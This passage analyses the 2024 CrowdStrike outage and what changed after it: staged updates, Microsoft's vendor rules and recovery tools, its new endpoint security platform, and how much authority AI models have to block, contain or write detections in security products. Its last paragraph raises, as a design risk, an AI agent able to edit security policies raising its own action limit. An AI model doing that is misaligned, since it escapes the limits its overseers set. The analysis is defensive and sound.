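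Companies could also spread the risk across an industry without each buying two products. If three of the six large airlines used one vendor and three used another, a failure at either vendor would leave three airlines flying, and they could carry some of the others' passengers. But each airline chooses the product that suits it best and has little reason to pick another for the sake of its competitors' customers.

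## Checking how far changes since 2024 have reduced the reach

A company that divides its machines between two vendors still cannot control how either one tests updates or what Windows does when a driver fails. The vendors and Microsoft control these, and they have changed their practices since July 2024. CrowdStrike now releases detection content in stages. Microsoft has set release rules for security vendors, built tools that remotely repair machines that cannot start, and opened an interface that lets security products leave some of their kernel work to Windows.

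None of these changes reduces the number of machines that run a vendor's software. They mostly slow remote updates and shorten failures, and do much less to limit the software's privileges on each machine.

### Staged release of detection content

According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, content that has passed testing now goes first to a small group of machines. CrowdStrike watches them for crashes, slowdowns and bursts of false alarms before moving the content to a larger group or withdrawing it. Customers can also choose where and when new content arrives, so a hospital can allow it on its office laptops before its records servers.

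In the formula D = N × e × f, staging lowers e, the share of machines that receive a faulty update before the vendor withdraws it. Suppose CrowdStrike had 17 million Windows machines in July 2024, half of them were online, and every machine that received the file crashed. Sending the file to all of them at once gives:

17,000,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 8,500,000

If CrowdStrike had sent it first to 1% of the machines and stopped there, the result would have been:

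17,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 = 85,000

That is a hundredth of the damage from the same faulty file, but the benefit shrinks quickly if the vendor notices the fault late. The group sizes below are invented.

| Share of machines sent the update before the vendor stops | Machines disabled |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85,000 |
| 10% | 850,000 |
| 50% | 4.25 million |
| 100% | 8.5 million |

The wait between groups therefore has to be longer than it takes for a fault to appear and for the vendor to notice it and withdraw the update. In July 2024 CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes, with machines crashing all over the world. If it had used these groups, waited an hour after the first one and still taken 78 minutes to react, the file would have gone out to 10% of the machines and crashed up to 850,000.

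A crashed machine can't report that it has crashed, so the vendor also has to treat lost contact as a warning. The problem is easy to spot if all 85,000 online machines in the first group disappear within minutes, but much harder if the fault crashes only one in 200. The vendor could mistake those 425 crashes for people shutting their laptops, and the same update would disable 42,500 machines if it were released to everyone. Crash reports sent after a restart would help, but they would come only from machines that manage to restart.

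The choice of machines for the first group also matters. If a fault affected only computers running a certain medical imaging program, and 40,000 of CrowdStrike's machines ran it, a random 1% of the installed base would include about 400 of them. With half online, about 200 machines running the same program would crash together. A group of volunteers might include no hospitals, and then nobody would see the problem until the update reached everyone else.

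Customer control can make this worse. Each hospital has good reason to hold back its most important servers, but if every hospital does, no server of that type gets the update early. A better arrangement is to put a backup server in an early group and the main one in a late group.

### When staging does not help

Some faults appear only after an update has reached every group, because they take longer to develop than any reasonable wait between groups. For example, a program may use a little more memory each hour until the machine runs out after a week, or it may fail on a particular date.

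Staging protects well against accidents but much less well against sabotage, because an attacker can create such a delay on purpose. In 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting its operators. A small first group would have shown nothing unusual during that time. An intruder who controlled the vendor's release system might also be able to skip the stages.

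Staging an urgent update leaves customers who are waiting for the new rule exposed to the attack it is meant to stop. If one content update in 10,000 would disable every machine that receives it, sending an update to 8.5 million online machines at once would disable 850 on average. If the attack is hitting 20 customer machines an hour, holding the update back for six hours exposes about 120, so staging is better. If the attack is hitting 1,000 an hour, the same delay exposes 6,000, so sending the update to everyone at once is better.

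Even then, the vendor can still test the update on live machines first. A ten-minute hold would expose about 170 machines to the faster attack, fewer than 850, and a fault like the one in July 2024 would probably appear in that time. The comparison is crude because ransomware usually harms a machine more than a crash does, and an average hides the difference between small daily losses and one large failure. But it supports a short first stage for nearly every update and a longer one for routine updates.

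Staging also becomes harder to manage when updates are frequent. Before the failure, CrowdStrike was sending 10 to 12 content updates a day. If each took a day to reach everyone, about 10 to 12 would be rolling out at any moment, and the company would have to work out which one had caused any crash.

### Microsoft's requirements for security vendors

CrowdStrike adopted its new process voluntarily, but Microsoft now requires something similar of other security vendors through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for companies that make security products for Windows. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), version 3.0 of the programme requires members to release updates gradually to successive groups of machines, monitor the results, and test their incident response procedures.

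Since 1 April 2025, vendors have had to meet Microsoft's new requirements to keep their signing rights for antivirus drivers, according to the company's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025). This gives Microsoft a strong means of enforcement, because a vendor that lost these rights could not ship new kernel drivers.

A penalty this severe is hard to use. Cutting off a large vendor would leave its customers without driver fixes, including security fixes, and would look like an attack on a competitor. The threat probably works best on small vendors and those that want to avoid an argument.

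It is also unclear how much the requirements changed vendors' practices. CrowdStrike said by June 2025 that it had met all of them. SentinelOne said it had followed such practices for years. WithSecure, a Finnish company, said its work to meet the requirements had included improving how it released updates, which is better evidence of an effect. All three statements are the vendors' own accounts, published in a Microsoft announcement.

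The words "gradual" and "monitoring" are vague enough that a vendor could send an update to 1% of its machines, wait five minutes and send it to the rest. Customers who want to know how much protection they have can ask each vendor for the size of its first group, the shortest wait before the next one, and the conditions under which staff may skip the process. These details are especially important for content updates, because CrowdStrike already staged its program updates in July 2024.

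### Repairing machines that cannot start

Repair was the slowest part of the July 2024 failure because someone had to visit many of the machines. Microsoft has since built several ways to avoid such visits. They reduce h, the number of hours until a machine works again, but don't change D, so they affect the harm to whoever depends on the machine.

The main tool for recovering from a widespread failure is quick machine recovery, which Microsoft released in August 2025. When a Windows 11 PC repeatedly fails to start normally, it starts the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs. This system connects to the network, and Microsoft can send it a fix, such as an instruction to delete a faulty file. The PC can then start normally.

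Microsoft turned the feature on by default only for Windows 11 Home. Administrators decide whether to use it on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which most CrowdStrike customers are likely to have. A company that never turned it on would again have to repair machines in person. The first version also needed a wired connection, though Microsoft said in November 2025 that support for company Wi-Fi networks would follow.

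Microsoft has given administrators more control over recovery from smaller failures. Intune, its service for managing company computers, is meant to show which PCs have entered recovery and send them repair scripts. An administrator could also make a PC download Windows again and rebuild itself. Point-in-time restore returns a PC to its exact state at an earlier time. It became generally available for Windows 11 in July 2026, according to Campus Technology's *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11* (2026). Using it would presumably remove any work an employee had saved only on that PC since then.

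An example shows how much these tools could help. The previous section's table gave an office laptop 16 hours of lost use. If remote repair fixed 80% of crashed laptops in two hours and the rest still took 16, the average would be:

(0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 16) = 4.8 hours

That is a 70% reduction. But quick machine recovery is a Windows 11 feature, and the machines that matter most are often servers. For virtual servers in its own cloud, Microsoft planned separate recovery controls in the Azure Portal, where customers manage them. A hospital that keeps its records server on site should check what would work there before relying on remote repair.

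Microsoft also announced a mode for public displays, such as airport flight boards, that turns off the screen 15 seconds after an error message appears. The mode hides the error but does not restore the flight information.

Remote repair creates some new reach, because Microsoft can now change a machine before Windows or the vendor's endpoint agent is running. This ability makes the tool useful, but it means customers must trust Microsoft's repair channel as well as its ordinary updates.

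### How the Windows endpoint security platform works

Staging and repair limit the damage from a fault in a kernel driver. The Windows endpoint security platform (WESP) is meant to make such faults rarer by letting vendors do without some of their own kernel code. In the study *WESP* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher DbgMan worked out the platform's design by reverse-engineering the finished software.

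Suppose a security product wants to stop word processors from starting a command prompt.

1. The product's user-mode service writes a rule that describes the event and the response. A Microsoft library turns the rule into a compact form that the kernel can process quickly.
2. The service connects to a Microsoft driver in the kernel and submits the rule. Windows checks that the service has permission to do this.
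3. When the word processor tries to start a command prompt, the driver records the attempt as an event of a known type, with details such as which program is starting which.
4. The driver compares the event with the rules it has received.
5. If the rule matches, the driver notifies the product, blocks the action, or both.

The driver contains no detection rules of its own. It recognises 45 types of event, and a rule can stop a program from starting, block a registry change or make a file operation fail.

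Rules can also remove some of the access that one program has to another. When a program opens another running program, Windows gives it a handle, a reference that comes with a list of permitted operations. An intruder's tool might request a handle to the part of Windows that holds login secrets, with permission to read its memory, and a rule can remove that permission. Microsoft's description of the platform calls this area the Object Manager, after the Windows component that keeps track of handles.

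The compact form of the rules is a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no conditions. In the example above, the driver first checks whether the program making the request is a word processor. If it is, the driver checks whether the new program is a command prompt, and blocks it if so. A diagram can combine many rules, but each event follows a single path that never loops back, so the driver always reaches an answer within a fixed maximum number of checks.

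Because the driver can block an action by itself, Windows doesn't have to wait for a user-mode program to decide. This partly answers CrowdStrike's objection that waiting could freeze the machine. Decisions that depend on a long record of past events are harder to fit into a fixed rule, so products will presumably keep making those in user mode.

### Would it have prevented the July 2024 crash?

The CrowdStrike rule that crashed customers' computers watched for suspicious named pipes. Pipes are among the events DbgMan lists, so a vendor could probably write a similar rule for the platform. The vendor's code would read the file containing the rule in user mode. If it misread the file, the security product would crash but Windows would keep running, and the product could restart and download a corrected file.

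The machine might have less protection for a while, though. If millions of machines were affected at once, attackers would have an unusual opportunity, and the failure would be much less visible than a blue screen. In most cases a customer would still prefer this to a crash, but would need a way to detect it.

The platform still processes rules in the kernel, where DbgMan found that a driver applies them and blocks the actions. Microsoft's description of the platform as moving antivirus enforcement "from the kernel to user mode" is therefore imprecise. The vendor's code moves out of the kernel, and Microsoft's code replaces it there.

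Microsoft's driver should be safer than many that it replaces, partly because it is written in the programming language Rust. A Rust program that tries to read the 21st item in a list of 20 normally stops instead of reading whatever lies beyond the list. In a kernel driver, that stop can still crash the machine unless the programmer has provided a way to recover. The input a rule requires could also still differ from what the driver supplies. Microsoft makes both the rule compiler and the driver, but CrowdStrike also made both of the parts that did not match in July 2024.

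Microsoft has added recovery mechanisms to Windows that it says are designed to restore the system if a security product or one of its rules causes an error during startup. Disabling a bad rule would break the cycle of crashes and restarts that trapped machines in July 2024. But the mechanisms have to be hard to trigger on purpose, or an intruder could disable a rule by causing a few failed starts.

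Access to the platform needs the same care, because anyone who could submit rules could block any program on the machine, including the security product. DbgMan found that the service's access token, the record Windows keeps of what a running program may do, must contain a particular entry. The service must also run as a protected service, so an intruder with administrator rights can't simply connect to the driver.

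### Who is adopting it

The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, a little over two years after Microsoft started work on it. Eight companies, including Microsoft, have given dates for products that use it.

| Company | Product | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
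| Microsoft | Defender | First quarter of 2027, in preview |
| ESET | Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
| Trellix | EDRF | First half of 2027 |
| TrendAI | Vision One | First half of 2027 |

These dates are weak evidence of how much kernel code each product will drop. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the change as a partial transition. A product could use the platform for one minor function, keep all its drivers and still appear in the table. Bitdefender's first release is a free antivirus product, with other products due more widely in early 2027.

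The first version of the platform also leaves gaps. Microsoft says it covers file systems, processes, the registry and the Object Manager. A product that inspects network traffic with a separate driver, as Sophos's did in 2024, would presumably still need that driver. Products that check firmware or control attached devices would presumably still need their own drivers too.

As of early December 2026, the platform has done very little to reduce the risk of a mass crash. Vendors that adopt it will reduce that risk only when they retire the drivers it can replace.

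### The dispute over kernel access

Microsoft wants less code in the Windows kernel. It says its Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme for preventing and recovering from failures, addresses events like the CrowdStrike outage, and it lists moving security products out of kernel mode among its responses. It also expects kernel code for other purposes, such as printing, cameras and networking, to decrease significantly over the coming years.

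Microsoft has not set a date for closing the kernel to other companies. In November 2025 it said it would continue to support their kernel drivers, including where Windows offers no alternative. It also announced required safeguards in the tools used to build these drivers, and ways to isolate drivers so that a fault in one does less damage. These measures may matter more than the platform for any vendor that keeps most of its kernel code.

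CrowdStrike looks likely to be one of them. In a statement published by Microsoft, Alex Ionescu, now CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, welcomed the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on". This describes an addition to kernel-level protection, so it gives no reason to expect that CrowdStrike will remove its main driver. Bitdefender instead called the platform an alternate foundation outside the kernel.

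ESET, a Slovak security company, was more direct, saying after Microsoft's September 2024 meeting with vendors that security products must keep the option of kernel access to continue innovating and block future threats. By June 2025, ESET described its work with Microsoft on the platform as productive and said it was giving detailed feedback to prevent any loss of security or performance.

ESET's argument is about attacks that do not exist yet. If intruders find a way to hide malware so that it produces none of the platform's 45 event types, a vendor with its own driver can write new code to detect it, but a vendor that relies entirely on the platform has to ask Microsoft for a new event type. Its customers stay exposed until Microsoft adds one. This is a real drawback, and Microsoft would have to add event types quickly to keep it small.

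But the argument supports keeping the option of a driver more than keeping everything vendors now run in the kernel. A vendor could use the platform for the events it covers and a small driver for the rest. It could also keep a driver ready for an emergency without installing it on every machine.

A simple check of CrowdStrike's progress will be whether its new version, due in 2027, runs the content interpreter in user mode. If it does, the most likely route to another crash like the one in July 2024 will be gone. If the interpreter is still in the kernel, customers will be relying on the length check that CrowdStrike added after that crash, on better testing and on staged release.

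### Competition and the 2009 undertaking

Vendors also have a commercial reason to be wary. Microsoft now designs the interface, decides who may use it and sells Defender, which competes with the other vendors' products. It could give Defender better information than its rivals receive, or add the events Defender needs before it adds theirs. A rival that asks for a new type of event may also reveal its plans to Microsoft.

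Microsoft has tried to meet this concern by involving its rivals. Cimpanu says that major security companies took part directly in the design, and that Microsoft did this to avoid accusations that it favoured Defender. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* reports that even CrowdStrike, whose executives have long criticised Microsoft's security products, gave feedback. Sophos praised Microsoft's "thoughtful approach to equity among its security partners", though companies that depend on Microsoft's cooperation have reason to be polite in its announcements. Defender's own version is due only as a preview in early 2027, after Sophos and Bitdefender expect to release theirs, so Microsoft has not obviously given itself a head start.

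European competition policy limits how far Microsoft can restrict access to Windows, though people often overstate this limit. In July 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company could not close off Windows as Apple had macOS, because of an understanding with the European Commission. He was referring to an undertaking that Microsoft gave in December 2009 after complaints about how it treated competitors.

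In the part on security, Microsoft committed to documenting the Windows interfaces that its own security products use and making them available to other companies' security products. If Defender uses a kernel interface, rivals must therefore be able to use it too.

The undertaking requires equal access, which need not be access to the kernel. Microsoft could move its own security products to user mode and offer the same interfaces to everyone. It could also require staged releases or stricter driver tests, as long as it didn't use them to favour Defender. After the outage, the Commission said that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to meet threats if it respected competition law.

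The new platform's kernel driver is part of Windows, but it does work that security products used to do. If Microsoft closed the kernel to other vendors, it could say that Defender used only the public platform, as its rivals did. The rivals could reply that Microsoft's security business still had a driver in the kernel under another name. Nobody needs to settle this dispute as long as Microsoft allows third-party drivers.

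### What a vendor can still do

A vendor that moved all its code to user mode could still disable machines with a wrong rule. In April 2010 an update from the security company McAfee wrongly identified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. McAfee's software removed the file, and many Windows XP machines lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

A vendor could make a similar mistake through the new platform, for example with a rule that blocks a program employees need to log in. Microsoft could protect essential parts of Windows from such rules, and start-up recovery may catch some of them. But Microsoft cannot protect every important program, because it doesn't know which ones a hospital or an airline depends on. A rule that blocked an airline's crew-scheduling software would ground its planes even though Windows was still working normally.

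The platform also doesn't change remote commands or containment, since neither needs a kernel driver, so it does little to prevent anyone from directing machines. Its main benefit is fewer accidental crashes, and the reduction could be large once vendors retire their old drivers.

However, customers of different vendors will depend on the same Microsoft driver. In the previous section, each of two vendors had a 1% yearly chance of disabling all its machines. Suppose moving code out of the kernel cuts this to 0.2%, but a flaw in the shared driver has a 0.05% chance of disabling every machine that uses it.

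| Chance in one year | Separate kernel drivers | Shared Microsoft driver |
|---|---|---|
| A company with one vendor loses all its machines | 1% | About 0.25% |
| A company split between two vendors loses all its machines | 0.01% | About 0.05% |

The figures are invented, but many others would give the same pattern. A company with one vendor becomes four times safer, while a company that paid for two becomes five times more likely to lose everything. That chance is still small, but it rises because almost all of the remaining risk comes from a component that both products share.

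## Finding where AI makes decisions in these products

Security software needs rules or judgments about what to block and which machines to disconnect from the network, whether it runs in the kernel or in user mode. AI already makes some of those decisions. Its authority depends on what the product uses it for. A model that summarises alerts for an analyst has no control over any machine, while one that orders containment can take a hospital server off the network.

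### Classifiers inside the endpoint agent

The AI closest to the privileged software is a classifier, a model trained on harmless and malicious files to classify new files as one or the other. It runs on the machine and analyzes the file and sometimes a program's behavior. If it classifies a file as malicious, the endpoint agent can block that file in moments, without human approval.

According to CrowdStrike's review of the July 2024 failure, the company delivers these models only with new sensor versions, not through its faster content updates. The models therefore go through the same staged release as program code, and a customer who stays two versions behind also keeps the older models.

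The customer's administrators set the policy for whether a detection leads to a block or only an alert. They can't stop a particular block because it happens before they see it. They can exempt the file afterwards so it runs next time, but any work the block interrupted is already lost.

### Cloud systems that order containment

Unlike a classifier, which judges one file or program at a time, Microsoft's automatic attack disruption tries to recognise a whole attack and cut off the machines and accounts the attacker is using. Microsoft says the system runs in the cloud and combines reports from endpoints, user accounts, email and online applications into a single incident. It uses several kinds of model, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. According to Microsoft, it can also work across a customer's machines when Defender for Endpoint is the only Microsoft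 security product installed.

The system can take four main actions:

- **Contain a device:** block communication with a suspicious machine.
- **Isolate a device:** block most of a compromised machine's traffic for a limited time, leaving its connection to security services. Microsoft offers this as a preview.
- **Contain a user:** make protected machines refuse a suspicious account's log-ins, file access and connections.
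- **Disable a user:** suspend the account itself.

A single decision to contain a user leaves the account in place but makes endpoint agents across the company start blocking it. Mistakenly containing an administrator who is repairing a server could lock out the person best placed to fix the problem.

Microsoft introduced user containment as an "on by default" capability and said this would help small businesses that lack security staff. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how a security administrator can exempt particular accounts, network addresses or groups of devices. To turn off automatic attack disruption entirely, the customer has to open a support case and explain why. Microsoft advises against both exemptions and turning it off, because an attacker who reaches an exempt machine can keep using it.

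Staff can also choose how much automation applies to a group of devices. At the highest level Defender contains devices automatically, and at the lowest it takes no automated action. The levels in between differ mostly in which folders Defender may clean up without approval, and the strictest of these requires approval for every remediation action.

Microsoft says it keeps the confidence of its containment decisions at 99% or higher, based on real use. This measures precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. If the system ordered 10,000 containments at 99% precision, about 100 would be mistakes. The figure does not cover attacks that the system misses. It also depends on how Microsoft sorts correct detections from mistakes, which it does with expert review and machine learning.

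Before releasing a new detector widely, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, where it records detections without acting on them, and then deploys it in stages. Audit mode is a good way to find a detector that would contain too many machines, because its mistakes don't disconnect any of them.

Reversing a containment is simple once someone notices it, though employees may have been locked out for hours by then. Staff can select the device or account on the incident page and release it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Microsoft also provides an undo button in the list of past actions.

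### Assistants that sort alerts

Security teams often receive more alerts than they can investigate. CrowdStrike says AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many detection leads as people do. To help teams handle the volume, it offers Charlotte AI, a group of language-model tools that investigate alerts and advise staff. For each alert from CrowdStrike's own products, the triage tool gives a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation.

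CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* states that the product takes no automated response actions by default. The AI agents supplied with it can only produce information, summaries and recommendations until an authorised member of the customer's security team configures them to do more. Charlotte AI also cannot show users data they don't have permission to see.

Staff can ignore a recommendation they disagree with, and there is no action on a machine to reverse. An alert that Charlotte AI wrongly labels harmless is harder to correct. If the customer has set up a workflow that closes such alerts automatically, an intruder may stay on the network because nobody investigates. Staff can reopen the alert, but they first need a reason to doubt the label.

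CrowdStrike advertises more than 98% accuracy for its triage tool, measured by how often the tool's decisions match those of the analysts in its Falcon Complete service. Agreement with experts is a sensible test, but a single percentage can hide the most important errors. If 95 of every 100 alerts were false alarms, a program that called every alert a false alarm would agree with the experts 95% of the time and miss every attack. Customers therefore need to know how often the tool dismisses real attacks and how often it treats false alarms as real.

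### AI agents that can call response functions

In the same product family, CrowdStrike lets customers put a language model inside an automated workflow that can run without human intervention. The model can, for example, assess whether company policy calls for isolating a device, according to SecurityBrief UK. Later steps in the workflow can act on its answer.

Customers can also build their own AI agents in a CrowdStrike tool called AgentWorks by describing the job in plain language. They choose what data the AI agent can see, which tools it can use and what event starts it. If those tools include response functions, the AI agent can isolate a machine through the endpoint agent without having any of its own code on that machine.

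Customers also decide how much approval each workflow needs, from a person's consent before an action to fully autonomous execution, according to CrowdStrike (2026). This gives the AI more authority than the company's earlier marketing suggested. When CrowdStrike launched the triage tool, it promised "bounded autonomy", with analysts retaining control over final decisions. Under full autonomy, analysts control the settings but no longer make each decision.

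CrowdStrike supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, both for its own AI agents and for other companies' agents that connect to its products. A customer who gives an outside agent access to response functions is trusting the agent's maker as well as CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike provides several controls over custom AI agents: role-based permissions, approval steps, spending limits, and logs of each action. Administrators can also restore an earlier version of an agent that starts to behave badly, but this does not undo the actions it has already taken. Staff can usually reconnect an isolated laptop quickly, but they may need days to recover a deleted file or reverse a command that changed settings on 500 servers.

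### One alert from detection to containment

Suppose a script on a payroll clerk's laptop starts collecting stored passwords at two in the morning. A few minutes later, someone tries to log in to a file server with the clerk's account. The company uses CrowdStrike and has built a workflow for alerts of this kind.

1. The sensor detects the script. An administrator set the blocking policy months ago, so nobody needs to approve anything now. In this case the policy is to report the script without blocking it.
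2. Charlotte AI examines the alert, judges it to be a real attack and recommends isolating the laptop. A person may review the verdict, but the workflow can continue without one.
3. A language model compares the case with the company's rules, which allow the isolation of laptops at any hour but protect servers. A person wrote the rules, and the model judges how they apply.
4. The workflow reaches the containment step. If the company requires approval here, a person must give it. If the company has chosen full autonomy, nobody has to.
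5. The sensor cuts the laptop off from the network. An analyst investigates, removes the script and reconnects the laptop.

Without the company's workflow, the process would stop after the recommendation, and an analyst would have to order the isolation. Microsoft's attack disruption, by contrast, can act first and leave the analyst to review the result.

| Decision | Charlotte AI with default settings | CrowdStrike workflow with full autonomy | Microsoft attack disruption with full automation |
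|---|---|---|---|
| Is the attack real? | AI advises and a person decides | AI decides | AI decides |
| Should the laptop be cut off? | A person must order it | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| When can it reconnect? | A person decides | A person decides, unless the workflow does | A person can release it at any time; isolation also has a time limit |

Vendors argue that waiting for human approval takes too long. CrowdStrike reports that the fastest criminal intruder in 2025 moved from the first compromised machine to others in 27 seconds, which is too little time for an analyst to read an alert and approve a response.

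But that was the fastest case, and many attacks leave more time. Microsoft (2026) compares a phishing campaign that took about 14 days with similar recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Even in the faster case, an analyst who approved a response within ten minutes could still have protected many of those users. A company could reasonably let AI isolate laptops without approval but require approval before it isolates the few servers whose loss would stop everyone's work.

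### SafeMind

CrowdStrike announced SafeMind, an AI system it developed with the chip maker NVIDIA, on 1 September 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) says one model, Red Tempest, imitates an attacker and looks for ways into a network, while another, Blue Solano, works out how to defend it. CrowdStrike built both on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and trained them on data from Falcon sensors, its threat intelligence, its analysts' notes on security events, and 15 years of break-in investigations.

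Each model runs inside a harness, software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions. The harness determines what the model can affect. The same model could write a report in one harness and isolate machines in another.

CrowdStrike sets the attacker and the defender against each other in a digital twin, a replica of a company's network. NVIDIA (2026) describes a test on a replica of its own network:

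1. AI agents on the attacking side explore the replica, attack it and try to break in.
2. The defending side watches through Falcon sensors and writes possible detection rules.
3. It checks those rules and promotes the ones that pass.
4. The attackers try again, and the cycle repeats.

The replica lets Red Tempest carry out real attacks without endangering the machines that a company depends on. If it runs the same sensor as customers do, it also tests each new rule much more realistically than CrowdStrike's July 2024 rules were tested. Its main weakness is that it may leave out an old program that one department still needs, so a rule could pass every test there and then block that program on the real network.

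SafeMind's first commercial use is much narrower than this. CrowdStrike offers it through a service called Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience, in which Red Tempest looks for vulnerabilities in the code of customers' own applications and the components they rely on. Reviewing code requires no authority over the machines that run it. CrowdStrike says it will build both models into future products.

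NVIDIA wrote in September that SafeMind "ships natively" in Falcon, while CrowdStrike wrote that it "will operate" there. CrowdStrike's wording is the better guide because CrowdStrike makes the product and names code review as the initial offering. Neither phrase shows that Blue Solano is already changing rules or isolating machines for customers.

CrowdStrike also reported a detection rate 29% higher than that of leading general-purpose models, repairs six times as fast, and a 99% lower cost. Riley (2026), in *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab*, pointed out that the company neither named the other models nor described its method. The next day, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told an interviewer that SafeMind was 52% better than the best general-purpose model at identifying vulnerabilities and other issues, and 98% cheaper (Villamil,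 2026, *AI control plane emerges as George Kurtz details SafeMind*). The two sets of figures may come from different tests. Neither includes the number of harmless programs that SafeMind's rules would block, which is what a customer would most need to know before letting SafeMind act.

Companies that sell and install CrowdStrike's products expect SafeMind to help analysts more than replace them. In *CrowdStrike SafeMind Gives Frontier AI To Defenders* (Alspach, 2026), Jordan Hildebrand of World Wide Technology hopes SafeMind will take over much of the manual work of building and checking detection rules. Bill Fryberger of the consulting firm EY said it would speed up decisions, but "you're not going to replace the human at the end".

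### Whether AI can write or release content updates

Containment usually affects one customer at a time, while a content update can reach all of a vendor's customers. AI already writes some detections at both CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and CrowdStrike's cloud models can send their detections to the sensor.

CrowdStrike introduced those models in 2022. They produce indicators of attack, which are sequences of events that suggest an intrusion. If the classifier on a laptop rates a new program as only slightly suspicious, the cloud model can combine that result with how the program started, which other program launched it, and what CrowdStrike knows from elsewhere. If the evidence is strong enough, the model sends an indicator to the sensor, which compares it with events on the laptop and can stop the program. CrowdStrike says customers received the feature without having to configure anything.

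CrowdStrike said that its models had found more than 20 new patterns and that experts had validated them. But the models issue indicators while events are happening, too fast for an expert to check each one. It seems that people approve the general pattern and the model decides when it applies.

These indicators are content updates in the broad sense, though it is unclear whether CrowdStrike delivers them in channel files like the faulty one of July 2024. Its detection engineers write the rules in those files.

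SafeMind could take over part of that work, since one of its AI agents writes rules. In NVIDIA's test, the system also promoted rules by itself, but only inside the replica. Sending a rule to customers' sensors would be a much larger step, and CrowdStrike has not said who would approve it.

CrowdStrike (2025) announced a more limited rule-writing agent for another of its products. The AI agent recommends and adjusts correlation rules, which search collected security records for signs of an attack. A bad rule can flood analysts with false alerts or hide a real one, but it cannot crash a laptop because the sensor does not run it.

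Microsoft's Project Ire is an AI system that examines suspicious files much as a human specialist would. A language model uses tools that turn a compiled program back into readable code, studies the code function by function, and builds a chain of evidence for its verdict. A second component checks the final report against that evidence. In tests on Windows drivers, 98% of the files Project Ire flagged as malicious were malicious, and it caught 83% of all the malicious files.

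Project Ire, an AI system, was the first reverse engineer at Microsoft, human or machine, to write a strong enough case against a piece of advanced malware to justify blocking it automatically. Defender has since blocked that malware, according to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*. The AI therefore supplied the reasons for the block, but Microsoft does not say who or what released the detection to customers. Microsoft's *Project Ire* says the system will become part of Defender under the name Binary Analyzer.

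As CrowdStrike and Microsoft describe them, none of these systems lets an AI agent write a new rule and release it to every customer without human review. The agent mainly lacks permission, since AI can already write the rule and the vendor's update channel can already deliver it.

### How much security teams use these tools

In September 2026 CrowdStrike advertised AI that "reasons, decides, and acts at machine speed". Three months earlier, Gartner had found that security teams made only limited use of generative AI and AI agents, even though vendors were investing heavily in them. According to IT Channel Oxygen's report of the findings, the available generative features mainly helped with administrative work, such as summarising incidents and finding documentation.

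Both descriptions can be accurate, because CrowdStrike was describing what its product can do and Gartner was describing how customers use such products. A company may buy Charlotte AI, use it to summarise alerts, and never let it isolate a machine. CrowdStrike also gives qualifying customers a small monthly allowance of free use, so the number of customers with access would be a poor measure of how many rely on it.

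Some later evidence points to wider use. On its product page, updated for its September 2026 conference, CrowdStrike quotes a manager at American Express who says AgentWorks has let his team "rapidly advance select use cases". A director at the food company Mondelez says Charlotte AI helps analysts quickly understand what is happening. CrowdStrike also advertises a 90% cut in response time, based on a customer's own assessment. These examples show that large companies are doing more than experimenting, but CrowdStrike chose them, and none describes AI isolating machines without approval.

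Gartner's finding also leaves out much of the AI that already has authority over machines, because it concerns generative AI and AI agents. Classifiers have blocked files for years, and Microsoft turned on user containment by default. A security team that has never used an AI assistant may still depend on a model that can lock an employee out of every computer in the company. A company would have to check its blocking policies, automation levels and the approval setting on each workflow to find out how much authority AI has over its machines.

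## Judging what AI decision-making changes

Adding AI to endpoint security software matters because a model then makes decisions in place of a person or a fixed rule. This affects how well the vendor can test a decision in advance, how many machines share a mistake, how long people have to intervene, and how easily an attacker can influence the result. It doesn't put the software on more machines or give it new powers over them. If a model can isolate a laptop, an analyst could already do the same.

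### Testing a decision before it happens

A vendor can load a content update onto test machines, watch them for an hour, and then send customers the same file. CrowdStrike could have done this in July 2024 but didn't. An AI model, however, makes each decision only when something happens on a customer's machine. The vendor can test the model on a million past events and still not know how it will classify a program that another company releases next month.

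Fixed rules have a milder version of the same problem. An engineer who writes a rule against programs that read stored passwords may not know that a popular browser is about to add a password-import feature. But the engineer can read the rule and work out what it will match, which nobody can reliably do with a large neural network. If the rule blocks the browser, the cause is also easy to find.

More testing helps up to a point. Suppose a vendor wants to show that its model orders a wrong containment no more than once in 10 million judgements. If a test of n judgements produces no errors, a standard statistical rule puts the true error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The vendor therefore needs:

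n = 3 × 10,000,000 = 30,000,000

With 10 million machines each producing one judgement a day, the vendor could collect 30 million judgements in three days by recording the model's decisions without acting on them. However, the rule assumes that the judgements are independent, and they may not be, because many of the machines run the same programs. The result would also cover only the kinds of event that happened in those three days, so a Windows update the following week could still cause the model to make mistakes.

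The vendor or customer can also test the permissions around the model, which are fixed and much easier to check. Suppose an AI agent may isolate up to 20 laptops an hour but no servers. A tester can ask it to isolate a server and then a 21st laptop, and confirm that both requests fail. In a company with 5,000 machines, the agent can then isolate at most 20 in an hour, whatever the model decides. This works only if the limit is in software that the agent cannot change, because an agent with permission to edit security policies could raise its own limit.

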